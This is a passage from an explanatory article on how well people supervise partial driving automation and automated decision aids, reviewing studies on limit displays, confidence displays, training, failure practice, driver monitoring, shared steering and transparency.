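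Crash counts are hard to compare between makers because their reporting differs. A company whose cars automatically send it crash data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for owners to complain. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff read the driver's post on an online forum. Ford reported 35 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, and the NTSB thinks NHTSA's data are probably incomplete. A maker may report few crashes because its cars are safe, because it has few cars on the road, or because it doesn't hear about many of the crashes that happen.

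A more convincing study would compare similar drivers in the same car model on the same roads, with the system on and off, and count every crash above a fixed severity. Nobody outside the manufacturers has the data for this. In its BlueCruise report, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require every new car with partial automation to record what the system and its warnings were doing, and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.

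## What design and training can repair

Records like these would help investigators explain crashes but would not make anyone better at supervising the machine. Researchers have tried to improve supervision with displays, training, attention monitors and new ways of dividing the work between person and machine. A remedy for one weakness often does nothing for another. For example, feedback on how well the person and the machine have each performed can correct a wrong comparison between them, but it doesn't warn a driver that the car is about to reach a limit.

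### Displays of limits and confidence

A driver using adaptive cruise control can feel the car brake, but not how much harder the system could brake. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, gave drivers that information in a simulator. The cruise control kept 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead and used at most a third of the available braking power. A small dashboard screen showed a yellow shape that sank as the gap closed, widened as the car gained on the one ahead, and grew taller as a collision came nearer. Dashed lines marked the cruise control's braking limit.

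Twenty-four people took part, some with the display and some without. In heavy traffic, the car ahead repeatedly braked harder than the cruise control could match. Drivers with the display braked sooner and had no collisions, while those without it had five. Both groups used the cruise control about as much when it was working normally, so the display did not discourage drivers from using it.

The display seems to have helped mainly by prompting extra early interventions. Seppelt and Lee sorted the interventions by how urgent the situation had become. In traffic, drivers with the display took over early 16 times, compared with 6 times for drivers without it. Late interventions were about equally common (35 and 31). The collision result is less certain than its published p value of .025 suggests. If both groups were equally likely to crash and the collisions were independent, all five would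 fall in the same group about 6 per cent of the time.

In a separate test, simulated rain occasionally made the radar lose the car ahead. The shape faded as the rain got heavier, and froze whenever the radar lost the car. The display had no significant effect on braking in this test, but drivers tended not to use the cruise control in the rain, so they experienced too few failures for a fair comparison.

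A display like this can show only the limits that the software can measure. The software can calculate how close the brakes are to their maximum, but if it has misclassified a stopped lorry as a road sign, the screen will show an empty lane.

Some limits depend on how good the machine's information is. To help users recognize these limits, designers have tried displaying the machine's confidence. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only its overall reliability, which could not show them which piece of advice to doubt, while the other half saw continual updates on its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse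 their first response to the ice when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better.

Confidence displays have also helped in simulated cars. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues describe an experiment by Helldin and others (2013) in which seven bars on the instrument panel showed how certain the automation was. Drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things, yet they took back control faster than drivers without them.

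Kunze and colleagues tested 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car, whose users may do something else until it alerts them to drive. A stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel sped up from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, which makes the car's sensors less reliable. The drivers searched for targets on a tablet until the car signalled them to take over, seven seconds before a collision. Those with the heartbeat display took over more safely than those without it, but the display significantly increased their workload and interfered with the tablet task. Designers might accept these drawbacks in a car that the driver has to supervise, but they take away some of the freedom that a Level 3 car is supposed to provide.

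Helldin's result also suggests a risk, because drivers who look away when the bars are high are relying on the machine's estimate of its own reliability. That works if confidence falls before the machine fails, as it can in fog or on ice. But on a clear, well-marked motorway, the reported confidence may stay high even when the software has discounted a stopped car.

### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

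Training can cover limits that no display can detect, but there are many such limits. In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) tested whether drivers need to learn every limit of two advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. One training video explained situations where the systems may fail. The other focused on the driver's responsibility and showed what could happen when a driver did or did not pay attention.

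The two groups of viewers did not differ in how much they knew afterwards or how they intended to rely on the systems. Both videos lowered trust in situations where the systems might fail. DeGuzman (2023) reports in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that people who had never used such systems became better at judging from dashcam clips when a driver should take over, whichever video they saw. Experienced users did not improve significantly. Immediately after training, people who had seen the video about limits were more inclined than the other group to say that a system would fail, whether or not it would, but this difference had disappeared several weeks later.

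Both videos changed participants' intentions only modestly. Before training, 61 per cent said they would be more likely to do other things at the wheel if they had the systems, and around half still said so afterwards.

The list of limits had drawbacks. Fifteen of the roughly 30 people who saw it said there were too many limits. One saw little point in having a system that worked only in perfect conditions and still needed full attention. Among newcomers who saw that video, 44 per cent became less interested in using the systems, compared with 13 per cent in the other groups, but DeGuzman found no statistically significant link between interest and training. If the loss of interest is real, training meant to prevent misuse could discourage people from using the systems. Two other newcomers took the list as reassurance, saying they would feel more comfortable doing something else when none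 of the listed situations applied.

The difference between the approaches was clearer in a simulator, where every car warned drivers who looked away for three seconds. Before any sign of a hazard, drivers trained on responsibility made 75 per cent fewer glances of three seconds or more at a distracting task than untrained drivers, and 65 per cent fewer than drivers trained on limits. The size of the first reduction is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 90 per cent. Drivers trained on responsibility also took over sooner than either of the other groups, but training did not affect whether drivers took over.

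In the journal version of the experiment, DeGuzman reports that untrained drivers also took over sooner than those trained on the system's limits. A list of limits may make drivers hesitate while they work out whether the situation is on it. A driver who has learned only to watch the road and be ready has less to work out. This explanation is untested, but it fits the comments from the two newcomers.

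*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) compared seven kinds of training on driver-assistance systems, including videos, practice in a real car, question-and-answer feedback and a lesson on avoiding distraction and overtrust. In two experiments for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, with 60 people each, all the kinds of training generally improved knowledge, and feedback improved it most. But none led people in a simulator to make significantly better decisions about switching the systems off in situations where the systems would not work reliably.

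Each group had only about 15 to 20 people, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Still, the result matches the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, in which drivers knew the car's limits and hit the obstacle anyway. A driver can pass a test on a system's limits and still fail to act on that knowledge, so test scores alone don't show that a course makes anyone safer.

Bad training can do harm more easily. In another AAA Foundation study, described by Autonomous Vehicle International, 90 people drove the same car after one of two briefings. Half heard an upbeat account of a system called "AutonoDrive", and the others heard about the limits of "DriveAssist" and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive group was more confident afterward, and some were overconfident. Because the two groups heard different names as well as different briefings, the study cannot separate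 the effects of the two.

### Practice with failures

People who check a machine too little usually know that it can fail, but they have never seen it fail, or not recently. Trainers can show them a failure by causing one on purpose.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During practice, half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults.

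In the main session, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Errors in Bahner and colleagues' experiment | Warned only | Warned, and saw the aid miss faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

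Practice with failures greatly reduced errors the first time the aid missed a fault, which matters because a supervisor may meet only one such failure in a career. Each group had only about ten students, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance (p < .01). By the second miss, the group that had only been warned had caught up. The first miss had presumably taught them the same lesson, but learning it that way would be much riskier on a spacecraft than in a simulator.

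Practice did not make students any less likely to follow the aid's wrong diagnosis. They had learned to watch for missing alarms, and during quiet periods they checked the system about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the other group. But they had not learned to doubt the aid's diagnosis when an alarm did sound. Of those who followed the wrong diagnosis, 80 per cent had not checked all the readings that could have disproved it, and the other 20 per cent followed it despite having checked them all.

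An earlier experiment by Manzey's group found the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses during practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Training therefore has to include each important kind of failure.

The benefit may also fade. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that experiencing failures affected people's behaviour more than experiencing the aid working well. But these experiments lasted hours, and a driver may go for months without seeing a failure. Airlines could repeat the practice at each simulator session, but car owners have no such sessions, and deliberately making a car fail on a public road would be dangerous.

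### Handing the task back for a while

Another way to restore attention is to return the task to the person at intervals. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried this with the same kind of flight simulation used in the earlier gauge experiments. In three half-hour sessions, people did the tracking and fuel tasks while a computer monitored the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, some had to monitor the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the computer took over again.

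During the first 40 minutes, all the participants caught few of the computer's failures. Those who then worked the gauges manually for ten minutes caught significantly more failures afterward than those whose gauges stayed automated throughout. The manual period helped whether the researchers assigned it regardless of performance or only to people who had been monitoring poorly.

Ten minutes is a fairly small part of a 90-minute session, but choosing when to hand back a task is harder in real work. Handing it back when the person is already busy could cause the error the change was meant to prevent. Each change also gives the supervisor another mode to keep track of.

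Some researchers have tried using brain activity to decide when to switch a task between manual and automatic control. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, reports two experiments. In the first, a computer calculated how engaged people were from electrical signals at the scalp and switched a tracking task accordingly. Other participants had the same pattern of switches, regardless of their own brain activity. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly, although the first group should have done better if the timing mattered. However, people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency had better situation awareness with the brain-based system.

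The two results do not directly conflict, because the studies switched different tasks. Parasuraman and his co-workers handed back the monitoring task, so people spent ten minutes looking at the gauges they had been neglecting. Bailey and colleagues switched the tracking task, which may leave a person more alert but gives no practice at checking the other machine. Earlier studies of the same brain-based method found better tracking, which was the task being switched.

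In the second experiment, people could press a button to turn on automatic tracking for ten seconds at a time. They reported more workload and managed their resources worse than people whose tracking switched between manual and automatic in the same way but outside their control. Deciding when to use the automation was an extra task, as it is for a driver who keeps considering whether to take over.

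### Monitoring the driver

None of these methods helps much with a driver who is looking at a phone. A car can detect this with a camera aimed at the driver's face and respond with escalating warnings, then a lockout.

In March 2024, IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* graded the safeguards in 14 systems from nine manufacturers. None was rated good, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The acceptable one was Teammate with Advanced Drive on the 2022–24 Lexus LS. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), the marginal ones were General Motors' Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist with Navi-Link. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Beta) were among the poor ones. The ratings apply to the models and software IIHS tested,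 some of which manufacturers have since changed.

A good rating requires a system to monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position. Monitoring both catches some lapses that either check alone would miss. A steering sensor cannot detect that a driver with a hand on the wheel is reading a message, and a camera that checks only the eyes may miss that both hands are full. The system must also use several types of escalating warning and involve the driver in automatic lane changes.

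These ratings grade a system's design and do not measure how many hazards its drivers miss. A highly rated monitor could still fail if drivers learned how to satisfy it, as the Tesla drivers did with their silent warnings. The details of its timing also matter. In the San Antonio crash, very brief glances at the road reset BlueCruise's timer.

Monitors also make mistakes. In DeGuzman's simulator, the visual warning failed to appear in 39 per cent of the cases where it should have, and appeared in about 3 per cent of the cases where it should not have. Drivers who had more false warnings looked at the distracting task for longer. They may have learned to ignore the monitor, or the eye tracker may have worked less well for people who looked away a lot. Production systems may be more or less accurate than this laboratory one.

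A stricter monitor can irritate attentive drivers with warnings, and they may respond by leaving the system off or looking for ways to defeat the camera. A lockout is more problematic because it returns the whole driving task to someone who has just shown that they are distracted or sleepy. It makes sense mainly as a deterrent, or after the car has brought itself to a safe stop.

Even a perfect eye tracker would not have prevented the collisions in Victor and colleagues' experiment, because all the drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle. A camera cannot show whether a driver who is watching the road expects to have to act.

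### Sharing the steering

One way to keep drivers ready to act is shared steering, in which the driver can move the car within its lane without the system switching off or pausing. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an online survey of 1,260 regular users. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allowed shared steering, while Super Cruise and Autopilot did not.

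The owners watched videos of a motorway from the driver's seat, with the system on. In one, a pickup truck towing a trailer drove with its wheels on the line beside the driver's lane. In another, it weaved in and out before the driver passed. Owners whose cars allowed shared steering were less likely than owners of the other two systems to say they would drive hands-free, by 40 per cent beside the steady truck and 48 per cent beside the weaving one. They were also more likely to say they would steer to one side, by 26 and 29 per cent respectively. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about driving hands-free.

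These are relative differences, so if 20 per cent of the other owners would have kept their hands off the wheel beside the steady truck, a 40 per cent reduction would bring that to 12 per cent. The answers also record only what people said they would do, and the owners had chosen their own cars. But each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not, which helps balance the comparison.

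Most owners believed that their system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did, so their answers seem to reflect habit more than knowledge. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene if they will have to switch the system back on each time. If she is right, designers can make drivers more likely to intervene by making it less of a nuisance to do so. This requires no training, which is an advantage over methods that depend on people's memory.

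Shared steering can go wrong when the driver and the car steer in different directions. George and colleagues tested two modes. In the first, the car kept applying force to the wheel while the driver steered. In the second, it gave way once the driver pushed hard enough, and took control back after the driver had let go for more than a second. When the car headed for a motorcycle it had not detected, drivers in the first mode had to steer against the car's force. Participants said that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control. A lane-keeping system should therefore yield quickly when the driver wants to leave the lane. The experiment had only 24 young participants, and the researchers treat its results as preliminary.

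### Less automation or clearer automation

To help supervisors keep track of a situation, designers can leave them more of the work. The robotic-arm experiment suggests that this can work, since people coped better with a wrong guide line when they were still moving the arm themselves. But intermediate automation is less helpful than fuller automation on every normal run, in exchange for limiting the damage on a rare bad one.

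Wickens hopes that transparency can avoid this trade-off, a possibility he calls a "free lunch". Transparency here means showing people what the automation is doing and why, or giving them a clear view of the data it uses. If people lose track because they cannot see what the machine is doing, a better display could restore their awareness while the machine keeps doing the work. It may not help much if they lose track because they are no longer acting.

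In the air traffic experiment, 48 people used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. An ordinary radar screen shows aircraft from above, so it gives little sense of which ones are climbing or descending. Half the participants also had a side view that showed the aircraft's altitudes and the recommended route. When the aid made its first bad recommendation, performance fell much less among people with the side view. They also did slightly better when the aid was right, and answered more questions about the traffic correctly.

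Transparency did not reduce the benefit of automation in this experiment, and it removed much of the harm. But the side view gave participants information that the others badly needed, and it might have helped them even without an aid. A controller who already had a clear sense of the altitudes might gain less. Wickens notes that nobody has run the full experiment, with failures at both low and high degrees of automation. Without that experiment, this result cannot settle the dispute over the lumberjack effect.

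A side view is also easier to use for a controller at a desk than for a driver, because a driver who is studying what the car has detected is not looking at the road. Kunze and colleagues' heartbeat display added to workload, which suggests that even a very simple display can be a burden when the eyes are busy.

### Whether to keep the supervisor

Some critics conclude that people will never be good monitors of reliable machines, whatever designers and trainers do. Much of the research supports them. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* argues that practice, training and instructions are not enough. The remedies researchers have tested reduce particular errors without eliminating them. For example, most of Bahner and colleagues' students still followed bad advice after practice with failures.

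The critics' case is strongest for cars. IIHS describes partial automation as a convenience feature and says there is no evidence that it makes driving safer. This weakens the usual justification for accepting the harm from poor supervision, which is that the automation provides a larger benefit. It is hard to justify asking people to do a job they are bad at, with other people's lives at stake, to make long drives easier.

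Critics could conclude that regulators should restrict partial automation to roads where it rarely meets something it cannot handle. They could also conclude that manufacturers should reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the computer, which does not get bored, watches for hazards that may come only once in ten years. Automatic emergency braking already works this way, and crash data on Nissan Rogues suggest that the benefit is large.

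The remaining possibility is to build cars that need no supervisor. IIHS reports that Waymo's driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers do, which is a serious argument against treating the supervisor as unavoidable. But the taxis drive only in places and conditions Waymo has prepared for, so we can infer little from their record about a private car that its owner can take almost anywhere.

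Defenders of supervised systems can reply that useful machines will go on making mistakes for years, and that an imperfect supervisor is better than none. As Wickens points out, people use automation because it helps, and it can help a great deal while still failing occasionally. An airline would not give up autopilots just because pilots sometimes monitor them badly. It also cannot remove the pilots, because they deal with problems that no autopilot was designed to handle.

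A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. If a supervised machine makes *E* errors that would each cause a crash unless someone stepped in, and the supervisor catches a share *s* of them, then:

crashes = *E* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose people driving by hand have one crash per million miles on a certain kind of road. A system makes 20 dangerous errors in that distance, and its drivers catch 95 per cent of them. The one they miss causes a crash, so the supervised car is as safe as manual driving. The manufacturer then halves the errors to 10, but drivers get used to the better system and catch only 90 per cent, so there is still one crash. With no driver to catch the errors, the improved car would have 10 crashes in the same distance.

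Critics can point out that the manufacturer's improvement has achieved nothing, and argue that sales of such cars should wait until the machine alone makes fewer than one dangerous error per million miles. Defenders can reply that small improvements in supervision matter a great deal. If a better display or monitor raised the share of errors caught in the original car from 95 to 97 per cent, crashes would fall by 40 per cent, even though the driver would still miss 3 per cent of errors.

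Both arguments depend on how *s* changes as the machine improves, and nobody has measured that on real roads. The value of *s* probably also depends on how much time people have. Pilots in cruise and control-room crews often have minutes to work out what is wrong, with colleagues and instruments to help. Training, transparency and practice with failures have the best chance of working there. A driver at motorway speed may have three seconds, so either the remedy must keep the driver's eyes on the road and hands ready before the hazard appears, or the car must deal with the hazard itself.
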